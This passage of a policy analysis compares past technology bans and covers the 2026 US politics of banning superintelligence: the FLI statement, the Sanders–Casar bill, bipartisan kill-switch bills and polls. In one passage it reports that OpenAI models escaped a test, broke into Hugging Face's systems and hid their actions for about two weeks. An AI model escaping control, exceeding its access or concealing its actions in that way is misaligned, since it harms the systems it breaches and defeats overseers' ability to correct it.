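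The rider's supporters have not lost a vote in Congress. Manhattan Genomics had said it was lobbying to revise the clause, and attendees at the Berkeley conference had heard rumors that Congress might drop it, but the House kept it in the 2027 bill it passed on 4 June 2026, as Newberger and colleagues report. The Senate Appropriations Committee finished releasing its own drafts of the twelve spending bills on 16 November, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026). If Congress passes another stopgap on the same terms before 11 December, the rider will continue without a separate vote.

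## Whether broad coalitions caused the bans

Across the four cases, the technologies with more varied opponents did not consistently end up with firmer bans. They should have if broad coalitions cause bans, as Tegmark argues.

| | Biological weapons | Blinding lasers | Reproductive cloning | Germline editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Democrats in Congress and academic scientists; Nixon's officials chose germs | Sweden and the Red Cross; in Congress, three Democrats | Clinton, on federal money; Republican opponents of abortion, on a statute | A Republican subcommittee chairman |
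| Party difference | 0 points (Senate, 1974) | Unknown: no names on record | 61 points (House, 2001); 69 (House, 2003) | Unknown: voice vote in 2019 |
| Ideological range | Mostly liberals before the decision, nearly everyone after it | Human rights groups, doctors, blinded veterans | Anti-abortion groups, some feminists, left-wing critics of biotechnology | Anti-abortion groups, pro-choice critics of biotechnology |
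| Organised opponents | Joint Chiefs of Staff | The Pentagon, until September 1995 | Nobody for cloning a child; scientists, patients and industry against the full ban | Scientists and patients who wanted mitochondrial replacement; start-ups since 2025 |
| Value given up | A working programme of doubtful military use | A nearly finished weapon with no stated military need | Little that many people wanted | Very few US births from editing; mitochondrial replacement |
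| Form | Executive decision, treaty, statute | Treaty | Funding limits, an untested FDA claim, some state laws | Yearly rider |
| How well it held | The US complied; the Soviet Union cheated | No clear breach; dazzlers stay legal | No human clone demonstrated | No known US case; twins in China in 2018 |

The coalition for a full cloning ban had the widest ideological range in the table, but it never won a federal statute. The pressure against biological weapons came mainly from Democrats and academic scientists, yet an executive decision, a treaty and a criminal law followed. These two cases rule out the strongest forms of Tegmark's theory, because they show that a broad coalition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a campaign to succeed, though it may still improve the odds.

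The party differences do not show that partisanship decides whether a ban passes. Cloning has the only large differences and is the only one of these technologies on which Congress passed nothing, but the House passed the full cloning ban twice despite that gap. The zero difference for biological weapons comes from a vote to approve something already done.

The dates are more useful evidence of the coalitions' role. Laird warned Kissinger about congressional inquiries before the 1969 review began, and members of Congress were writing to Clinton about lasers months before Perry changed the policy. In both cases, a fairly narrow coalition got officials to consider the issue, and the officials then decided the policy. The embryo rider differs because the alliance across the abortion dispute helped keep the ban in place but had not created it.

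### What each case gave up and what it spared

Barnett and colleagues would explain the bans in the table by the small value given up in each case. A fair test is to compare each banned technology with a closely related one that the same people were considering at the same time. This holds constant many other possible causes, such as the president in office or the public mood.

After the same review, Nixon gave up germ weapons but kept tear gas, which American forces were using in Vietnam. Ford gave up most first use of tear gas only after the troops had left. Both decisions fit the view that a weapon's usefulness decided whether it was given up. But usefulness was not the only difference between the two weapons, since germ weapons could also start an epidemic that spread beyond anyone's control.

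In the second pair, landmines and blinding lasers, the weapon that faced the weaker campaign was banned first. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer 2020) describes a landmine campaign of more than a thousand organisations, with help from Princess Diana and the first public advocacy campaign in the Red Cross's history. The effort against blinding lasers was less concerted and relied more on expert meetings. Yet in 1995 governments banned blinding lasers but not landmines, which their armies were using.

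But more than 120 countries banned anti-personnel mines two years later, partly because campaigners had changed how much governments valued them. According to Rosert and Sauer, armies had regarded mines as efficient and indispensable. Campaigners used studies to argue that mines had little offensive value and hardly affected the outcome of wars. If a coalition can lower a weapon's perceived value, then a ban attributed to the weapon's low value may also be the coalition's work. The rules of the talks also helped, because only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, and two-thirds of them could decide.

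The comparison between reproductive and research cloning is the weakest support for the claim that a technology's value decides whether it is banned. If that were so, Congress should have banned reproductive cloning and allowed research cloning, as Britain did, but it banned neither. Reproductive cloning's low value made it easy to condemn, but agreeing on a law was still hard. The comparison is also a poor test of the claim, because research cloning drew stronger moral objections as well as greater demand.

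The claim fails for germline editing, because the rider that bans it also blocks mitochondrial replacement, a related technique that some families want. The Democrats who helped to restore the clause in 2019 knew that. Those families are few and had less influence than an army or an industry, but the ban did take away an option they wanted.

In the two pairs that fit best, biological weapons with tear gas and blinding lasers with landmines, campaigners were pressing for restrictions on both weapons. The contrast can therefore suggest that officials under pressure concede whatever they least mind losing. It doesn't show whether they would have conceded anything without the pressure. It also doesn't show that people never give up things they value, which would require cases where the stakes were higher.

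### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons look like such a case. Armies used poison gas throughout the First World War, and in 1969 the Joint Chiefs insisted on keeping nerve gas to deter the Soviet Union. In January 1993, the United States and more than 130 other countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing, acquiring and using these weapons. The convention also requires members to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors.

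The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 on 24 April 1997 (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*). All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favour (National Center for Public Policy Research, *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty*, 1997).

- Republicans voting yes: 29 ÷ (29 + 26) = 52.7%
- Democrats voting yes: 45 ÷ 45 = 100%
- Party difference: 100 − 52.7 = 47.3, or about 47 points

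With 100 senators voting, the treaty needed 67 votes, so the Democrats needed 22 Republicans to join them. It would have failed if eight supporters had switched sides. The treaty therefore needed a bipartisan coalition to pass, but it is unclear whether the same was true of the unanimous vote on biological weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had powerful supporters in the United States. In *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997) list the chemical industry, the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs. Ronald Reagan's administration had drafted most of the inspection rules, and George H. W. Bush's had signed the treaty. In a poll of 1,000 adults, 84% were in favour. Smithson and Parachini, who worked for ratification themselves, openly describe how nearly it failed.

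In September 1996 the White House withdrew the treaty because the Senate seemed likely to reject it. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, had just come out against it, and the Clinton administration had done little to win votes. The following month Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, so the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, still refused to let the treaty out of committee. He wanted concessions on other subjects, including a reorganisation of the State Department. The Senate eventually attached 28 conditions, one of which forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Trent Lott, the majority leader, announced his support only at the last minute, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Senate Approves Treaty To Ban Chemical War*.

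The opponents objected to the treaty, not to giving up poison gas. Krepon and colleagues note that no senator asked for the United States to start making nerve gas again. Eagle Forum (1997), a conservative campaign group, warned that inspections would expose companies' secrets and that such treaties diminished American sovereignty. Caspar Weinberger and other former officials thought that cheats would escape detection and that the most dangerous countries would stay out. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, so critics of this kind had much less to attack. Iklé had advised against treating its weak verification as a precedent. Negotiators gave the chemical treaty stricter verification, which made it stronger but harder to ratify.

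The United States sacrificed less by joining the convention than it seems, because it had already given up most of what the treaty required. Congress ordered the destruction of the ageing American stockpile in 1985, and the Army began destroying it in 1991. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, which urged senators to vote no, accepted that the country had ended its programme unilaterally. For the United States, the treaty was mainly a way to make other countries do the same.

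Twenty-eight years after Nixon's decision, the government was still protecting tear gas, a chemical that its forces expected to use. One of the 28 conditions required the president to certify that American forces could still use it in several kinds of operation, even against combatants. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) reprints Clinton's certification, which covers peacekeeping missions and operations in other countries' wars.

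### The chemicals that destroyed ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays and earned their makers billions of dollars. In 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed governments to halving CFC production and use by 1998, and later agreements extended this to a complete phase-out.

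In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge Reagan to seek deep cuts, and on 14 March 1988 it approved the treaty 83 to 0 (Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*). The main dispute was within the administration. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024) show the Interior Department, the budget office and others trying to weaken the American position, while the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency defended it. Paul Gigot, a young White House aide, complained that the policy would ally the Reagan administration with Germany's Green Party. In June 1987 Reagan sided with the State Department on every point, and the White House chose not to publicise that he had overruled members of his cabinet.

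That resembles the quiet decision on germ weapons, but the officials were under outside pressure. The Senate had already made its view clear, and the State Department expected that, without a treaty, the courts would force the EPA to restrict American companies alone. Without an international rule, industry would therefore probably have faced a worse domestic one. Companies and scientists who opposed the full cloning ban were in a much better position, because they could keep working if Congress passed nothing.

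Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks the main explanation is that the Montreal Protocol's benefits to the United States far exceeded its costs. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) cites an EPA estimate that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits were $1,373 billion even if no other country joined. Reagan's economic advisers, who were sceptical at first, estimated that the benefits of the first round of cuts were about a hundred times the costs.

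He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, whose costs to the United States would exceed the benefits, according to influential studies. George W. Bush said a 95–0 Senate vote showed a consensus against it. The two parties agreed in both cases, for one treaty and against Kyoto, so their agreement alone can't explain why only one treaty succeeded.

Not everyone accepts that the calculation was the cause. Reiner Grundmann, a sociologist of science, challenged Sunstein's account in a 2012 post, *Ozone Histories of Convenience*. The archive's documents also leave room for doubt. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answers, and six days later he approved the strict position. Both the economists' study and the advice of his secretary of state, George Shultz, were available to him, and the chief American negotiator credited Shultz with the result.

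Substitutes made the bargain possible, though they were not ready when governments signed. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had attacked the science in the 1970s. American industry changed its position in 1986, and DuPont backed an international freeze. *There's money in the air*, a study of the company's strategy, finds that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that DuPont had already identified promising alternatives, so regulation offered it a new and better market. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), Robert Falkner similarly credits the chemical industry as a whole with helping the protocol succeed after first opposing it.

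Yet in 1988 CFC users were still complaining that nothing else was as efficient and durable, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported. DuPont introduced its first range of hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) refrigerants in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*.

The order of events only partly supports Barnett and colleagues. Their argument requires a close substitute, but in 1987 governments had only a credible prospect of one. Earlier regulation had helped create that prospect, because the EPA's 1978 ban on most CFC aerosols gave American producers a reason to look for alternatives. This is close to Drago's reply that people can change the incentives.

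HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve an amendment to phase them down (Bloomberg Law's *US Ratifies Kigali Climate Treaty to Slash Super-Pollutants* (2022)). Democrats and their allies held 50 seats, so at least 19 Republicans must have voted yes. The coalition was broad, and many of its members expected to profit. Deseret News' *United States to phase down super pollutants* reported that the lead sponsor was John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and that supporters expected $4.8 billion in extra exports. NRDC's *Senate Ratifies Amendment to Global Treaty Phasing-Down Super-pollutant HFCs* notes that environmental groups and the US Chamber of Commerce were on the same side.

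### What comparative researchers have found

Scholars who compare weapons bans usually give campaigners more credit than Barnett and colleagues do. Rosert and Sauer used earlier research on how international norms form to list things that campaigns do, including describing the harm simply, recruiting influential organisations, pressuring governments and choosing a good forum. They then looked for each item in the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

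The two successful campaigns had most of the items, and each had a message that anyone could grasp, that blinding is cruel or that mines maim civilians. The campaign against autonomous weapons had many organisations behind it but no photographs of victims and no typical injury. Engineers can also add autonomy to almost any weapon, so it is hard to say which weapons a ban would cover. Only 30 states supported a ban in 2020, and none had taken the lead as Canada had on mines. Rosert and Sauer predicted that the strategy would probably fail, and proposed asking for a rule that humans must keep control of weapons, rather than for a ban on a category of weapons. Ziegler's report of minimal consensus in Geneva in November 2026 is consistent with their prediction.

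They conclude that their comparison confirms that the listed components are necessary, which is too strong a claim to rest on two successes and one unfinished campaign. They do acknowledge that they can't rank the components or identify a combination that guarantees success. Sauer also belongs to a committee that campaigns on autonomous weapons, though the article criticises his own side's strategy.

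In his work on landmines, the political scientist Richard Price studied how campaigners attach a new prohibition to an old one, which he calls grafting. Opponents of mines compared them to weapons of mass destruction, which also kill indiscriminately and escape their users' control, and argued that using mines should be just as unthinkable. Nina Tannenwald's work on the taboo against using nuclear weapons supports the point that stigma needs a bright line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Tegmark's argument about cloning belongs in this tradition. Implanting a cloned embryo is a bright line, which may be one reason the stigma against it has lasted without a federal law.

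In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas studied a wider range of cases, including any technology that people delayed, abandoned or never built, whether or not anyone banned it. His examples include radiological "death dust", a Soviet forerunner of the internet and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. Some projects ended because they were expensive or redundant, others because of bureaucratic quarrels, and a few because of concern about risks, treaties or public opinion.

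Maas concludes that restraint is more common than we would expect if states acted purely out of self-interest. But motives are hard to establish, and Maas says many of the roughly 160 candidates on his list need much more investigation. He is also cautious about applying the history to AI. Past restraint was easier when a project was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell before it was finished, and when one institution controlled it.

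Recent work has come more from practitioners than from people testing theories. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, is a guide to messages, partnerships and tactics for campaigners who find the political climate hostile. It is useful evidence of what experienced campaigners believe works, but campaigners are not well placed to tell which bans would have happened without them.

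### Why four remembered bans cannot give a success rate

People cite biological weapons, blinding lasers, cloning and germline editing because they remember them as banned. These cases are not a random sample of attempts to stop a technology, so even if all four had succeeded completely, we couldn't use them to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

The same problem affects claims about what causes success. Suppose campaigners try to ban 100 technologies, 80 with a broad coalition and 20 with a narrow one, and one attempt in ten succeeds in each group. Breadth makes no difference to the chance of success, but eight of the ten successful attempts will have had broad coalitions. A historian who studies only the successes may therefore conclude that breadth works, and would need to count the 90 failures as well to see that it doesn't.

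The sample of cases people remember is biased in two opposite ways, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Failed campaigns are easily forgotten, which makes bans look easier than they are. Rosert and Sauer mention depleted uranium, a weapons issue that the leading humanitarian organisations neglected and that led to no negotiations. But Maas points out that weapons designed and then abandoned are easier to forget than dangerous weapons that were built, so people may underestimate how often restraint happens.

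Cloning is a lucky exception, a failure in Congress that is on the list because many people wrongly remember a federal ban. The neighbouring technologies also add failed attempts, since efforts to prohibit tear gas, mines and research cloning were unsuccessful, at least at first. But these are still only a handful of cases, and they came to light because they are related to a famous one.

Adding cases doesn't solve the problem if they are all chosen because restraint seemed to have occurred. AI Impacts and Maas both chose cases this way, so even 160 of them can't be used to estimate how often attempts at restraint succeed. To estimate that, a researcher would have to start with proposals, such as every weapon that governments tried to prohibit in a particular forum, and follow each to its result. Some of these results are known for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Rosert and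 Sauer report that blinding lasers are the only weapon its members have banned. In the other cases they agreed only on restrictions, and the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had to get their bans outside the convention.

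## Who wants to restrict superintelligence, and who does not

Congress has never voted on whether to ban superintelligence, so nobody can yet compare how the two parties vote on it. The evidence of who wants restrictions is signatures, speeches, sponsor lists and polls, and most of that support requires little sacrifice. Opponents of superintelligence range from socialists to a former strategist for President Trump. The main bill to ban it has two known sponsors, neither of them a Republican.

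### A statement that many kinds of people could sign

On 22 October 2025, Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which should stay in place until a broad consensus of scientists expects the work to be safe and controllable, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". These conditions make it a moratorium rather than a permanent ban. The statement does not define consensus or explain how to measure buy-in.

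Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and said it only demanded adequate safety measures. Other signers probably expect that its conditions will never be met, as some supporters of the 2019 call for a moratorium on germline editing did.

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the best-known early signers. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI; the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs under presidents of both parties; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call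 for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) treated Bannon's and Beck's signatures as a sign of unease about AI on the populist right.

Some people in the industry signed too, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures in its first newsletter after the launch. The Statement's website later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

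The list crosses ideological lines, but it is a weaker guide to Congress because the launch announcement named no sitting members. The American officials it featured, such as Rice and Mullen, had left office and did not have to answer to voters or donors.

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The institute had meanwhile been trying to turn the list into a movement. In early January 2026, about 90 people met at a hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else was coming. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials, progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president, and supporters of Trump, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an article reposted by the Institute for Family Studies.

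The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the institute published on 4 March. It contains 34 principles under five themes, including human control, concentration of power and corporate accountability, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Such a long list gives more people a reason to join, but makes it harder to tell which of them care about superintelligence.

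The same was true of the Pro-Human Assembly, which the institute held in Washington on 15 September. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) lists the planned speakers. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over safety fears. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children. Randi Weingarten, the president of a teachers' union, offered an agreement with Microsoft on pupils' data as a model for others. The Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, were also due to speak.

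Sanders told an audience of several hundred people, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes" (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Bannon spoke next and attacked the technology industry's "oligarchs" in language that Sanders might have used.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about what to do. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before doing anything at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He also thought Congress would take too long to pass a law and said, "This is going to have to be executive action."

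Jeremy Rifkin and the anti-abortion movement opposed cloning for different reasons but supported the same bill. Bannon, by contrast, is not known to have endorsed the bill Sanders was about to introduce. If the president acts alone, as Bannon wants and as Nixon did on germ weapons, Sanders's bill will be irrelevant.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, announced the bill on 3 September with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They presented the details on 23 September.

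An accident had helped them make their case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. A single model can run as many agents at once, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, puts the number of agents at more than 1,000. It also says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

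*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI more generally. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers, was running and had written rules for reviewing models. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

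People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves the company, though the summary does not define the phrase. The United States would also have to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop others from building superintelligence.

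The bill counts a system as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government. A system also qualifies if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so.

The second test is much easier to meet than the one in the Statement, which concerns AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under the bill, a system only has to match human performance, and the summary does not specify whether that means an average person's or an expert's. AI models that people already use can write, translate, program and answer questions in law and medicine about as well as many humans. A court could reasonably decide that this is a broad range of tasks.

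The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says these include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. The objection is strong because the sponsors justify the bill by pointing to models that have already hidden their actions and escaped control.

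Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The new department might be able to narrow the ban through its rules. But signing the Statement does not oblige anyone to support a bill that covers so much more. Tegmark's plan of agreeing first and settling the wording later is already meeting some resistance. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

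### Whether any Republican has joined

No Republican is known to have sponsored the bill. The announcement and the official summary name only Sanders and Casar, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described the bill's support as unclear when they announced it. Sanders arranged a private briefing in September at which Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra were to address senators of both parties, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

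Few Democrats have committed themselves either. Elizabeth Warren, a senator from Massachusetts, supported a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. On the day the bill launched, Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat from California, asked for a milder measure, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

The sponsors seem to see the bill partly as a way to influence their own side. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that progressives want it to be a priority for possible Democratic presidential candidates. That may help win over Democrats, but Republicans will find it harder to support a bill that its sponsors are using to shape a Democratic primary.

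On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Associated Press figures in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The next day, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. The election made supporters of a ban more confident, but there is no sign that it led any Republican to join them.

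The new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. Every bill that has not passed by then lapses, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce theirs again and look for sponsors in a different Congress.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote on the morning after the election that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. The final totals may differ, but these figures show how many Republicans a ban would need even if every Democrat supported it:

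| Step | Votes needed if all members vote | Democrats, on early projections | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate consent to a treaty | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto, Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto, House | 290 | 261 | 29 |

The rows on vetoes matter because Trump will be president until January 2029. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes that he can still block any federal bill. In practice, the sponsors would need many more Republicans than the table shows, because many Democrats have not supported a ban.

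Observers also disagree about what voters wanted. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, thought the results gave Democrats a mandate to rein in AI companies and data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Voters in at least 38 places approved bans or limits on data centres. Hashim argued that this was not "the AI election" and that AI did not seem to have decided how people voted, apart from in some local contests.

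Hashim's reading is more convincing on superintelligence. Tom's Hardware points out that people oppose data centres because of electricity bills and noise as well as AI. Sanders and Bannon both oppose them, and earlier in 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill for a national moratorium on building them. A moratorium could slow AI development, but residents who vote against a data centre because of noise may not have thought about superintelligence.

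### Bills with sponsors from both parties

Other proposals to control advanced AI do have Republican sponsors.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) | Make developers put the most advanced systems through an Energy Department testing programme before release | At least $1 million a day |
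| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) | Make large developers able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and let the government order them to | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, September 2026 | Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat, New Jersey) and Mike Lawler (Republican, New York) | Have a federal standards agency publish guidance on using AI agents safely | None; the guidance is voluntary |
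| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Senator Sanders (independent) and Representative Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies |

Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against an AI system that might cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Its response could range from limiting what a model can do to turning it off, depending on the threat. Companies would also have to report certain incidents and keep records for investigators.

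The bill generally covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. An accountant can check both figures, which is an advantage over a definition based on human cognitive performance. But a small company with a dangerous model might escape the rules.

The Alliance for Secure AI, which would not endorse the ban, supports the Kill Switch Act. So does the AI Policy Network, whose president, Mark Beall, had signed the Statement. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Beall said, whereas Sanders had wanted brakes to avoid a cliff. Someone who believes that superintelligence would be uncontrollable has little reason to rely on a kill switch, because the system might prevent anyone from using it. But a Republican who wants American companies to lead the world in AI can vote for the Act without changing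 his mind.

Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill on the same day that Sanders and Casar announced theirs. The progressive news site Common Dreams contrasts the two bills because the guidelines in the Stop Rogue AI Act would be voluntary.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill shows that Republican support extends to stronger measures. The bill would make it illegal to release an advanced AI system without taking part in its tests, and would have the Energy Department advise Congress about the risk that AI might reach superintelligence or escape human control. Its sponsors differ in ideology as well as party, since Hawley is a conservative who opposes abortion and Blumenthal is a liberal who supports abortion rights.

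Each of these three bills has one lead sponsor from each party, the minimum for a bipartisan bill, and none has become law. The sponsorships show that some Republicans will support compulsory rules for the largest AI companies, although none is known to have supported a ban on superintelligence, which the companies say they are trying to build.

### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to let states keep writing their own AI rules. In May, the House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, promoted a Senate version and agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the pause to five years. Blackburn then withdrew her support and proposed deleting the clause. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against deleting it.

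All 100 senators voted, so the party difference is easy to calculate, counting the two independents with the Democrats:

- Republicans voting yes: 52 ÷ 53 = 98.1%
- Democrats voting yes: 47 ÷ 47 = 100%
- Party difference: 100 − 98.1 = 1.9, or about 2 points

This vote exaggerates the agreement, much as the unanimous vote on germ weapons did. It took place in the early morning after the compromise had collapsed, and even Cruz voted to delete his own proposal. Senators who wanted to limit state laws had nothing to gain from losing in public. Many of those who did object to the clause were defending laws on children's safety, artists' rights or consumer protection, others were defending the states' authority to legislate, and nobody had to take a position on superintelligence.

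The dispute continued in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, worked on a draft bill that would limit what states can do. Members of both parties have therefore cooperated to restrict AI rules as well as to write them, and a bipartisan AI bill could do either.

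### What the polls asked

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults along with the Statement. According to Hardin, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the present system of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo, including people with no opinion. The 64% is a better measure of support for the Statement, but the institute was campaigning for it, and the announcement gave no figures by party.

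Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technology and national security, surveyed about 3,100 adults in April and May 2025. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent preferred to keep the rules, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. The 9-point gap between the parties is far smaller than in any of the House votes on cloning.

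In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 adults in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The parties differed more in another Pew survey that year, in which 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively. That gap may be because a Republican was president.

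So ordinary Republicans are roughly as worried about AI as Democrats are, but this does not show that they want a ban. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, which hardly anyone opposes, and Pew's did not mention superintelligence. None of these pollsters asked about prison sentences, a pause of unknown length or a new department, which might be unpopular with conservatives. Opinions about superintelligence may depend on the wording of the question as much as opinions about research cloning did.

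### Who opposes restrictions, and why

President Trump is the most powerful opponent of restricting superintelligence. In September 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. He does not object to every international agreement about dangerous technology, since he proposed in 2025 to use AI to enforce the ban on biological weapons. But he has little reason to ban superintelligence if he thinks it is worth winning.

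David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, has attacked even the milder proposals from AI companies. In December 2026, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that he had called one such plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to keep out competitors. Dean Ball had raised a similar worry about Tegmark's proposal.

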